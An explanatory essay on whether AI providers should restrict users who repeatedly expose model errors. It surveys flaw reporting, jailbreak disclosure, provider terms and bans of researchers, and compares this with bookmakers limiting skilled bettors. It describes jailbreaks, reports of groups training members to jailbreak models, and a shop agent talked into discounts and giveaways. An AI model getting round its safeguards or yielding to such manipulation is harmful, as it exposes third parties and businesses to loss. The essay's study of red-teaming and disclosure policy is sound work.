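# Should AI Providers Restrict Users Who Reliably Expose Model Errors?

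## What counts as exposing an AI error, and what counts as restricting a user

An AI provider is a company that offers an AI model to users and can close or limit their accounts. Most users find a model's mistakes by accident, if they notice them at all, but a few find them repeatedly. The provider can ban these few, limit what they do, pay them or leave them alone. The choice is hard because the user who costs the provider most may also be the one who shows it what is broken. Closing that user's account ends the cost, but the provider also stops learning from them, and the flaw remains for others to find.

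The same sale can lose a shop money and expose an error in the AI that runs it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its partner Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent in charge of a small shop in an office lunchroom, selling snacks and novelties to Anthropic's staff. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering stock or setting prices, as well as answering questions.) Anthropic reported that staff talked the agent into numerous discount codes and that it offered metal cubes for less than they had cost. Later, some employees tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the shop's second phase, credits these same employees with "red teaming" the shop, which means testing it by trying to make it fail.

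Anthropic gave the agent running the shop better instructions and tools and added a second agent as its manager, after which the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent. But the staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals and had moved on to other tricks. When testing in the office slowed down, Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Losses can fall because the flaw has been fixed or because the people who would have found it have stopped trying. A ban stops those people without fixing the flaw, but in the accounts it can look like a fix. The shop is a mild example because the sums were small and the company welcomed the tricks, neither of which is true for a provider that deals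 with strangers.

### Finding, exploiting and reporting

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common system for reporting AI flaws. It defines a flaw broadly, as a condition or behavior that allows a breach of a written or unwritten policy about a system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. It reserves "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, so a flaw can exist in a model for months before it hurts anyone.

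Finding a flaw means only that one person knows about it. Exploiting it means using it for gain or to cause harm, whether or not anyone else learns of it. Exposing it means making it known, to the provider through a private report or to everyone through publication. One person may do all three or only some, and different people may share the work. In the lunchroom shop, one employee brought out an error and another reported it. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the manager agent drew up terms for 400 pounds. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, forbids this kind of contract, and the manager agent dropped the plan.

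Exploiting a flaw can also expose it, but only by accident and only if somebody checks. For example, a shop owner will notice that a sofa sold for the price of a cushion only if they read the week's orders.

Finding an error and exploiting it can look identical to a provider. Testers are usually considered legitimate if they act in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) adopts the US Department of Justice's definition of good-faith security research, which covers work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve safety. The paper extends this definition to any behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. The definition depends on the person's purpose and what they do afterwards, and a provider can't see either in a log of prompts. A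 tester who wants to know whether a model will give forbidden help also has to ask for it, and so breaks the rules before having anything to report.

Reporting also takes effort. The *FLARE-AI* survey of 12 reporting systems found that one form had 53 fields and another had 7, and that only three systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Many researchers did not know which channel to use, or that a channel existed. So a user who finds a flaw and does not report it to the provider is not necessarily hiding it.

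### Three kinds of flaw

The most familiar kind of AI error is the false answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online, and multiple models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. False answers also appear in legal filings. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Charlotin, a Paris-based law lecturer, records cases such as Mata v. Avianca, in which a New York lawyer relied on precedents that ChatGPT had made up. By late December 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A false answer mostly harms whoever believes it, though the provider loses some reputation when people hear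 about it.

A bad decision by an agent that handles money or data directly harms someone, often a business that uses the provider's model. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a car dealer's chatbot that offered Zack Giacomelli enough for his BMW to pay off the loan on it. The dealer called soon afterwards to revoke the offer. Businesses cannot always back out, however. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues from that case and from agency law that a business should honor its chatbot's promises, because the business chose to deploy it and customers cannot tell which promises are authorized. Neither customer had tricked anyone, and people can profit from an agent's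 error without knowing that it is one.

The remaining kind concerns safeguards, the training or filtering meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to act against its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to companies, so both have a stake in how companies treat testers. Jailbreaks can harm people who have never used the model. The provider may also face serious consequences. An alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks led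 the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

Companies treat these kinds of flaw differently. Google, for example, sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts only three in its vulnerability program, while complaints about content go through other channels. A user can therefore investigate two flaws with equal care and find that the provider welcomes a report on only one.

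### What a provider can do

The possible responses run roughly from the lightest to the heaviest for the user:

1. Do nothing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply and nothing more.
2. Fix the flaw. This changes the model or the software around it and leaves the user alone. In the lunchroom shop, one of the most effective fixes was dull: Anthropic made the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted any.
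3. Pay the user. A bounty is a payment for a report of a flaw that meets published conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
4. Limit the account, for instance by allowing fewer requests a day or closing off some subjects.
5. Require identification, so that the user must show who they are, or which institution they work for, before going on.
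6. Ban the user, for a time or for good.
7. Sue. A company's terms of service impose legal rules on its users, so a breach can end in court as well as in a closed account.

A restriction is any measure against a particular user, including limits, identity checks and bans. A lawsuit goes beyond the user's account. A provider can close an account in seconds, while a proper fix may take months, which is one reason a company might choose a ban. A provider can also pay for a report and fix the flaw, ban the reporter and still fix it, or ban the reporter and leave the flaw in place.

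Even the threat of the heavier measures can have an effect. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. Under the companies' terms, these testers in effect faced the threat of bans or legal action, whether or not the companies meant to carry it out.

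### Five test cases

Five imaginary users cover most of the ground, and each has relatives in real life.

The teacher asks a chatbot questions in her own subject and publishes its wrong answers every week. She does this without taking or bypassing anything. Full Fact does something similar on a larger scale. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports from its benchmark of AI models.

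The shop customer repeatedly gets a shop's AI agent to sell to him below cost. In February 2026, the owner of a small British business wrote on Reddit that a customer had spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, up to 80 percent, before placing an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Only the owner's version of events is public. A shop like this usually rents its model from a provider, so both companies might want to act against the customer, though he may have no account with the provider.

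The private reporter is a researcher who bypasses a safeguard and tells the provider, and nobody else, how she did it.

The early publisher has found the same kind of jailbreak but posts it before the provider has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some people do this to get attention, to retaliate against a company that behaved badly, or to force a quick fix. Anyone who reads the post can use the method until the provider fixes the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed the first bounty programs for jailbreaks but left open how public this kind of work should be.

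Some groups look for flaws in AI models to exploit and don't report them. According to reports cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A provider learns what such a group has found only by monitoring its own systems, or after the harm is done.

### How betting odds work

Bookmakers take bets at odds they set themselves. For decades they have dealt with their own version of the shop customer, a bettor who wins because the odds are wrong. Many limit how much such a bettor can stake. Readers need a few terms to follow the evidence on how that turned out.

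Decimal odds are the number by which a bookmaker multiplies a winning stake to get the payout. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) gives a simple example: a £10 bet at odds of 2 returns £20, including the stake. The implied probability is one divided by the odds, and a bet with that chance of winning would break even over the long run.

Suppose Ann plays Beth at tennis, and a bookmaker offers odds of 1.60 on Ann and 2.50 on Beth. The implied probabilities are 1/1.60 = 62.5 percent and 1/2.50 = 40 percent, which add up to 102.5 percent. The true probabilities add up to 100 percent, because one of the two must win. The extra 2.5 points are the bookmaker's margin, or overround. If customers stake £62.50 on Ann and £40 on Beth, the bookmaker takes in £102.50, pays out £100 whoever wins, and keeps £2.50.

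Now a second bookmaker, also with a margin of about 2.4 points, offers 1.50 on Ann and 2.80 on Beth. A customer can put £62.50 on Ann with the first bookmaker and £35.72 on Beth with the second, spending £98.22 to collect £100 whoever wins. This is arbitrage, which means making a certain profit from a difference between prices, and it requires no opinion about tennis.

An informed bettor does have an opinion, and her estimates are reliably better than the bookmaker's. Suppose she correctly puts Beth's chance of winning at 45 percent. A £10 bet at 2.50 then returns £11.25 on average, so the bookmaker loses an average of £1.25 on each such bet. Her bet is also evidence that 2.50 is too generous.

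Market efficiency is the degree to which odds reflect the available information. Some writers set a stricter test for inefficiency. *Beating the House* (2019) calls a betting market inefficient when some strategy consistently makes a profit in it. Odds can therefore fail to reflect the available information without being inefficient in this stricter sense. Moskowitz (2021), in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, examined more than a hundred thousand betting contracts from four American sports leagues over almost three decades. Odds tended to drift between the opening and the close of betting as bettors chased teams with good recent results, and the game results then reversed the drift. The odds were wrong in a predictable direction, but by too little to cover the cost of betting. An error in the odds also doesn't always mean that the bookmaker misjudged the game. As *Integrity at Stake* (2026)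 points out, bookmakers also set odds in response to demand, which can pull the implied probabilities away from the true ones.

Betting is a useful comparison because anyone can check such claims. Economists can argue for years about whether a share's price was right, because there is no date when its true value becomes known. A bet is settled within hours or days by a result that, match-fixing aside, the betting doesn't affect, which is why Moskowitz chose sports. One result proves little, since a player with a 40 percent chance of winning will usually lose, but thousands of results are strong evidence. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) uses five bookmakers' odds and the outcomes for 90,014 football matches. With such records, a researcher can take every outcome that the odds gave a 40 percent chance, after removing the bookmaker's margin, and count how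 many happened. If 45 percent did, then regardless of what the bookmaker or bettor believed, the odds were wrong by five percentage points.

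## What AI providers forbid and whom they have cut off

Longpre and colleagues point out that the leading AI models require an account, unlike search engines, and that their answers are not public in the way that many social media posts are. So a provider that closes a tester's account also takes away her means of testing its models.

### Midjourney and Reid Southen

Reid Southen, an artist, examined Midjourney, a service that makes images from written descriptions. In January 2024 he and Gary Marcus reported in IEEE Spectrum that it had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning its images came too close to other people's work. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.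 Southen co-wrote the paper with Longpre, so this is his side of the story. Since Midjourney gave no reason, outsiders can't tell whether it objected to the copied images, the publicity or something else.

Midjourney also changed its terms. The December 2023 version warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and thereby cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues see the change as an attempt to deter research into copyright. The clause is worded to cover infringement, which many users might commit for reasons unrelated to research. But a tester can only show that a model copies protected images by getting it to produce one, and under the clause's wording she may then have knowingly infringed.

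Southen's finding reached the public despite the suspensions. But they made it more expensive to produce, and someone with less patience or money might have stopped after the first one.

At about the same time, OpenAI argued that research into its model by a much larger tester, The New York Times, amounted to hacking. The newspaper had sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023, and OpenAI used this argument to try to have the case dismissed. In both disputes, the flaw could have cost the provider money in court, which gave it a reason to resist exposure that had nothing to do with safety.

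### Bypassing safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid jailbreaking, but they differ on exceptions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, forbid them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services", and the terms themselves make no exception for testers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection (giving a model instructions that override the ones it should follow) "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, forbid both "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

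Anthropic and Google therefore require permission before a test. The private reporter, who acts on her own initiative, breaks the rules of all three companies unless she has already joined a program that covers her test. She breaks them even if her motives are good and she reports quickly, although both may well affect how the company responds.

OpenAI gives developers who build on its models nearly the opposite advice. Its *Safety best practices* recommends that they "red-team" their own applications with a wide range of inputs. Developers and individual users have separate contracts, so OpenAI isn't contradicting itself.

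The shop customer is a less clear case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the end users of products built on Claude, so it can bind him even if he has no Anthropic account. It bars him from bypassing restrictions "established within our products", but a rule against large discounts is the shop's restriction rather than Anthropic's, and an offer of a cheap sofa is not obviously a harmful output. If Anthropic decided he had broken its policy anyway, it could act against the shop, which is the victim, or leave the shop to deal with him.

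Posting a jailbreak can also break Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which forbids users to generate or distribute content that helps people get around safety filters. An early publisher who developed a jailbreak with the help of Google's model would break this rule by writing the method down and again by posting it. Posting a model's wrong answer about the French Revolution would not break it, because the answer doesn't help anyone get around a safety filter.

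### Automated questions, reverse engineering and rival models

To learn how often a model makes mistakes, a tester may have to ask it thousands of questions, and she will want a program to do it. OpenAI forbids individual users from extracting data or answers automatically. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) ban scraping, and they ban bots and scripts except where Anthropic explicitly permits them.

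Both companies make an exception for their APIs, the paid connections by which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Anthropic exempts access with an API key from its ban on bots, and OpenAI's *Business terms* allow data extraction as permitted through the API. For a benchmark maker, these clauses therefore mostly determine which service to buy. Midjourney's terms, in the version quoted by ConductAtlas, forbid any use of automated tools to generate images. A tester who follows them has to work by hand, which makes it much harder to tell whether the model copies images rarely or often.

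The ban on reverse engineering affects fewer people. OpenAI forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models, except where the law protects such attempts. A tester can find out what a model gets wrong without breaking this rule, but may break it by investigating why. Longpre and colleagues list a 2023 study in which Nasr and others extracted training data from language models in commercial use. Such extraction exposes a flaw, since the data may be private, but it also takes something the provider did not intend to release.

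All four companies restrict the use of their services to build AI models or competing products, and the wording varies in ways that matter:

- OpenAI forbids individual users to develop models that compete with it.
- Anthropic's new policy forbids training any AI model on Claude's answers without authorization.
- Google's terms cover machine learning models "or related AI technology".
- Midjourney forbids using its service to develop competing products.

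Companies write such clauses to stop rivals, but the clauses can also restrict people who train models to study errors. Suppose a researcher uses a chatbot's false answers to train a program that flags similar ones. OpenAI's business terms let her build and use the program but not distribute it or sell access to it, even to the people who most need it. Anthropic would require her to get permission before building it.

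ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic's terms for businesses don't define "competing product or service". A research group that trains a small model only to study a flaw may not consider itself a competitor, but it can't be sure that Anthropic would agree.

### Publishing wrong answers

The teacher who asks ordinary questions and publishes the bad answers does none of this. OpenAI's terms for individuals contain no clause against publishing benchmarks or mistakes. The company gives users ownership of what the model writes for them and warns that it may be wrong. Longpre and colleagues quote an OpenAI policy on publication that calls it important "for the broader world to be able to evaluate our research and products".

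Anthropic goes further and asks users to report inaccurate answers, by email or with the thumbs-down button. Users may also be rude when they do so. In November 2026 Anthropic began to forbid sustained, pointless cruelty toward its models, but *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that it exempted ordinary frustration and "model testing and research". The exemption applies only to the rule on cruelty and does not permit jailbreaking.

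Anthropic's consumer terms could still apply to the teacher, because they forbid using its services for any conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A weekly column of Claude's mistakes arguably does that. OpenAI has a looser clause that lets it close an account if it determines that the person's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Neither clause mentions criticism, and banning a teacher for publishing wrong answers would probably embarrass a company more than the answers did. Anthropic would also be punishing her for making public what it asks users to report. She is safe because the companies have little reason to act against her, but she would be unwise to rely on the contract, since Anthropic reserves the right to suspend anyone's access at any time without notice.

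OpenAI gives users its rights in its models' answers outright, while Anthropic does so only if the user has complied with its terms. Someone who jailbreaks Claude and wants to publish the result may therefore not have received those rights. This may not matter much, because Anthropic transfers only its rights "if any", and it may have none in text that a model wrote.

### What has changed since 2024

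In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared how seven companies treated people who tested their models. The protections in the table below mainly reduce the tester's risk of being sued, and a company can offer them and still close the tester's account.

| Company | Protection for testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives some reason when it acts | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
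| OpenAI | Security research, and from January 2024 academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Stress tests, if the tester reports harmful results immediately | No | No | No |

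OpenAI extended its promise to academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper, though according to the paper it was still unclear which activities the promise covered. Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its API in its ordinary usage policy, provided the attacker reported them. Such a rule was evidently feasible, though larger developers preferred not to write one.

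Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Anthropic's consumer terms now direct users to instructions for appealing a suspension. Google has its exception for people in its own testing programs, and its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page promises to notify users of its Gemini models when it confirms a violation. Anthropic runs programs that give approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences adjusted safeguards. But neither OpenAI's terms for individuals nor Anthropic's usage policy guarantees that an independent tester acting in good faith will keep her account, though she can appeal after losing it.

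The penalties a tester risks also vary by provider. Anthropic lists penalties ranging from a warning to slower or limited access to termination. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes an option to switch off a single feature, the one that lets Claude operate a computer, for accounts that show signs of misuse. Google's maximum penalty is more severe. A user who breaks its terms may lose their whole Google Account, according to ConductAtlas, and many people keep their email and documents there. Google's help page mentions consequences for repeated violations, so a single test is unlikely to lead to that penalty. A careful tester might still open a separate account or choose another company's model.

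### How often it happens, and whom it deters

As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, by March 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They didn't say how many suspensions there were or estimate how many people were doing such research, so readers can't calculate a suspension rate from their evidence. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

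Totals of closed accounts would not show whether providers have cut off testers either, because the totals also include spammers, fraudsters and people whose payments failed. To pick out the testers, a company would have to know each person's purpose, which its logs don't record.

Longpre and colleagues argue that the threat of suspension does damage even where companies seldom carry it out. A researcher often needs the same account for her other work, so a suspension over one jailbreak study can halt several projects. They report that many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Others might choose milder tests, such as using text when images would reveal more, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Few people would then learn of the flaw, and the provider may never hear of it.

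The evidence for this is testimony from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors call this an imperfect sample because everyone in it had chosen to do safety research. It left out anyone the threat had scared off completely, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. But the authors were campaigning for protection from bans, and at least one of them had been banned, which could make the effect look larger. I would not guess which bias is larger.

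Researchers' choices about which models to test are better evidence, because they show what people did. In the authors' experience, most independent testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's. Researchers can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta has no account to close, and OpenAI rarely enforced its rules. That pattern fits the theory, but it also fits more ordinary explanations, some of which the paper gives: OpenAI's models were powerful and widely used, and researchers often need access to a model's inner workings, which a downloaded copy allows.

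The same paper lists well over a dozen studies of jailbreaks and similar attacks, and notes that the terms of popular systems prohibit many of the findings in this line of research. So the threat did not stop everyone, but the list doesn't show how many other studies people abandoned or never began. Evidence from social media research hints that the number could be large. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. But those researchers were describing their own motives, and they feared a lawsuit, which is worse than a closed account.

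Researchers could test the claim using OpenAI's January 2024 change. If fear was holding researchers back, published tests of OpenAI's models should have increased afterwards relative to tests of models from Google or Midjourney, which offered no such protection. The comparison would need to account for changes in each model's popularity. It would also measure the fear of lawsuits better than the fear of bans, because OpenAI promised legal protection.

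### The providers' reasons

The reason companies give most openly is misuse. Anthropic says its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) drew on "new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development, and surveillance". The company had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. None of these users were exposing errors, but any of them could claim to be testing the model if that were enough to keep an account open.

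The same concern helps explain why Anthropic forbids banned users from returning under another account. A propaganda network that could sign up again would lose very little from a ban. The rule also applies to a researcher who believes the company banned her by mistake, and a persistent tester in Southen's position would break it by opening a new account.

The second concern is copying. Anthropic's policy refers to "model scraping" and "model distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and a rival can use it to gain some of a model's abilities without paying for the work that produced them. Distillers are hard to tell apart from people building large benchmarks, because both send thousands of varied questions and save every answer. They differ in what they later do with the answers on their own computers.

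Jailbreaks raise the same problem. Longpre and colleagues, who advocate more protection for researchers, say the main challenge for their proposal is telling legitimate researchers from malicious users at little cost to the company. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta dealt with this by reserving "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". This spares the company from having to prove that a tester meant harm, but it also lets the company judge the good faith of someone who has just shown its product to be faulty.

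Anthropic concedes in its current policy that its filters catch innocent people, saying that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". It uses human reviewers as well as automated systems. Reviewers can read a conversation in context, but the context may mislead them, because a skilled attacker can invent an innocent purpose and an honest tester may not have explained theirs.

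Longpre and colleagues add that the rules may deter researchers more than malicious users. Researchers who fear losing their accounts avoid studying flaws that malicious users continue to exploit. A ban inconveniences an attacker, who then needs a new card and email address, but a prohibition in the terms would not have deterred him.

A provider can also learn from users who report nothing. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic may train its models on conversations it has flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. A jailbreak attempt can therefore help Anthropic improve its safeguards, even if it fails and whatever the user intended, as long as Anthropic's systems detect it. If Anthropic bans the user and they move to another company's model, that company may learn from their attempts instead.

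## Why bookmakers restrict customers who win

A bookmaker can estimate in pounds what a skilled customer costs it, but an AI provider usually can't. Economists call this cost adverse selection. A firm incurs it when people who know more than the firm does choose when to deal with it. For example, a bookmaker offers odds on every match in a league, and an informed bettor can ignore most of them and bet only on those the bookmaker got wrong.

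### Trading with people who know more

The standard account of adverse selection in trading, *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985), models a stock dealer who quotes one price for selling a share and a lower one for buying it. Customers arrive one at a time. Some have inside information about the share, while others trade for personal reasons, such as a new job or a death in the family, and the dealer can't tell which are which. He has no costs, and competition keeps his expected profit at zero, yet he still has to leave a gap between his two prices.

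Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $90 or $110, with equal chances, and one customer in five knows which. The other four buy or sell at random. If the dealer both bought and sold at $100, he would break even with the ordinary customers and lose $10 on every trade with an informed one. So he has to allow for what an order tells him:

1. If the share is worth $110, 60 percent of customers will want to buy: all the informed ones and half of the rest. If it is worth $90, only 40 percent will.
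2. A request to buy therefore raises the chance of $110 from 50 to 60 percent, and the share's expected value to $102. The dealer sells at that price. By the same reasoning, he buys at $98.
3. Ordinary customers now lose an average of $2 per trade and informed customers gain $8. There are four ordinary customers for each informed one, so the dealer breaks even.

Ordinary customers cover the dealer's losses to informed ones, but his prices also become more accurate. After a customer buys, the dealer raises his buying price to $100 and his selling price to $103.85, and over many trades both approach the share's real value.

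Glosten and Milgrom showed that if informed traders are too numerous or know too much, the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices becomes so wide that nobody trades. The dealer then stops learning what informed traders know, because they reveal it by trading. The market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, everyone could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and recouped them on others.

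Shin (1992), in *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, applied similar reasoning to horse racing. In his model, some bettors know which horse will win, and the rest spread their money over the horses in proportion to the horses' real chances. Insiders bet a share z of the money, and a given horse wins with probability p. If that horse wins, the bookmaker pays out on all the insiders' money and a fraction p of the rest. Its expected payout on the horse is therefore the odds multiplied by zp + (1 − z)p². If its total margin is capped, the bookmaker does best by setting odds inversely proportional to the square root of zp + (1 − z)p².

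In a race between two horses with 80 and 20 percent chances of winning, a bookmaker that faced no insiders and made no profit would offer odds of 1.25 and 5.00. If insiders place 5 percent of the money, the break-even odds fall to about 1.21 and 4.46. An ordinary customer then loses, on average, about 3 percent of the stake on the favorite and 11 percent on the outsider. The bookmaker cuts the longer odds by more because an insider who knows that the outsider will win can win a lot with a small stake.

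A year later, Shin's *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims* (1993) used British racing odds to estimate how much of the money bet came from insiders. Other researchers have since applied the method to individual events. Whelan's *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (2024) argues that their estimates are unreliable because the method assumes that bookmakers pay out everything they take in. But Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, kept 10.7 percent of the money bet with its British and Irish sportsbook in 2022 and 11.8 percent in 2023. The method treats such a margin as a sign of losses to insiders. For an even contest with implied probabilities that add up to 105 percent, it would estimate that insiders had placed 5 percent of the money even if no insiders had bet.

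Whelan's criticism doesn't undermine the mechanism, but it does mean that odds alone can't show how much informed money a bookmaker faces. He also doubts that many bettors have a large advantage. Reports suggest that Starlizard, a betting firm run by the well-known gambler Tony Bloom, aims to make only 1 to 3 percent on its soccer bets.

### What an informed bettor costs

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on both sides of matches that it considers even. An ordinary customer wins half her bets and loses £5 for every £100 she stakes. An informed bettor bets only on sides that she knows have a 56 percent chance of winning, so she gains an average of £6.40 for every £100 (0.56 × 1.90 = 1.064).

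The bookmaker breaks even on bets when its losses to informed bettors equal its gains from everyone else. If informed bettors place a share s of the money, that happens when 6.4s = 5(1 − s), which gives s = 5/11.4, or about 44 percent. But the bookmaker also has to pay for staff, taxes and advertising out of its gross profit. That profit falls from £5 to £3.86 per £100 staked if informed bettors place 10 percent of the money, and to £2.72 if they place 20 percent.

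Like the share dealer, the bookmaker could offer everyone a worse price. To keep its £5 when informed bettors place 20 percent of the money, it would have to cut the odds to about 1.855. Ordinary customers would then lose just over 7 percent, and informed bettors would still gain nearly 4 percent.

But a bookmaker, unlike the dealer, knows who is betting. It can give each customer a stake factor, the share of the normal maximum bet that the customer is allowed to place. If the normal maximum is £500, the informed bettor gains an average of £32 each time she bets it. A stake factor of 1 percent limits her to £5 and cuts her average gain to £0.32. Other customers can still bet £500 at 1.90. The bookmaker still sees which side she chose, so it pays an average of £0.32 instead of £32 for the same information.

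### Telling skill from luck

A bookmaker that restricted everyone who was ahead would lose many profitable customers. After 100 bets at these odds, about 31 percent of ordinary customers would be ahead by luck, and about one in four informed bettors would be behind.

Bookmakers therefore also look at closing line value, which measures how much better a bettor's odds were than the final odds before the event. If a customer bets on a team at 2.10 and the odds fall to 1.95 by kickoff, her odds were almost 8 percent better than the final ones, whether or not the team wins. Someone who does this regularly is probably well informed, because the final odds are usually very accurate. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) compared the average closing odds of up to 32 bookmakers with the results of 479,440 soccer matches. After allowing for the bookmakers'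 margin, the implied probabilities almost exactly matched how often each result happened.

Closing line value doesn't show where a customer's advantage came from. She may understand the sport better than the bookmaker does, or she may know nothing about it and have noticed that one bookmaker is slow to change its odds after the others change theirs.

### How many accounts bookmakers limit

Some of the best public data comes from Massachusetts, whose gambling regulator asked the state's licensed betting firms for their customers' stake factors and closing line values. A staff memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) gives the results. On average, the firms had limited 0.64 percent of accounts as of December 10, 2024. Most of those limits were severe:

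| Stake factor | Share of limited accounts | Largest bet if the normal maximum is $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 12.7% | Less than $5 |
| 1–24% | 57.6% | $5 to $120 |
| 25–49% | 11.9% | $125 to $245 |
| 50–74% | 14.3% | $250 to $370 |
| 75–99% | 3.4% | $375 to $495 |

Bookmakers were more likely to lower limits for customers who consistently beat the closing odds, and more likely to raise them for customers who didn't. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to have VIP status. The memo doesn't give the strength of the relationship between beating the closing odds and being limited, so outsiders can't tell how many skilled bettors escaped limits or how many limited customers were unskilled.

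The staff looked only at closing line value and acknowledged that other factors probably mattered. Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the commission, listed several more reasons for limits in his slides for the same meeting. They include arbitrage, automated betting, syndicate betting, and "courtsiding", in which someone at the venue bets before news of a point reaches the bookmaker.

The commission then asked for data on the same accounts as of June 1, 2025. Most customers' stake factors were the same as six months earlier, even where their closing line value had changed substantially. So a customer who was limited after a lucky run of well-timed bets might stay limited long after the luck ended. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that the commissioners were particularly concerned about people who had been limited even though they were not taking advantage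 of the bookmakers. One wanted to know how such people could get out of the "box". The commissioners told their staff to start work on possible rules, including one on notifying customers.

British figures are much higher. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* reports that 31.9 percent of the almost 10,000 bettors the newspaper surveyed said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past 12 months. Including older restrictions, the figure rises to 43.6 percent. In the first survey, in 2023, the 12-month figure was 25.6 percent. The respondents volunteered, and people with a grievance about restrictions had more reason than most to answer. Readers of a racing newspaper may also bet more often and more skillfully than the average customer.

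Britain's Gambling Commission has since collected data from bookmakers. According to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*, the bookmakers restricted 643,779 accounts for commercial reasons in 2024, or 4.31 percent of active accounts. Customers with restricted accounts were twice as likely to be in profit as customers overall.

The survey and the official figure don't necessarily conflict, since the survey counted people and the regulator counted accounts. If bookmakers restricted 4.31 percent of accounts at random, someone with nine accounts would have about a one in three chance of having at least one restricted. Restrictions aren't random, and the survey doesn't show how many accounts its respondents had. But serious bettors often use several bookmakers to find the best odds, which probably explains part of the difference.

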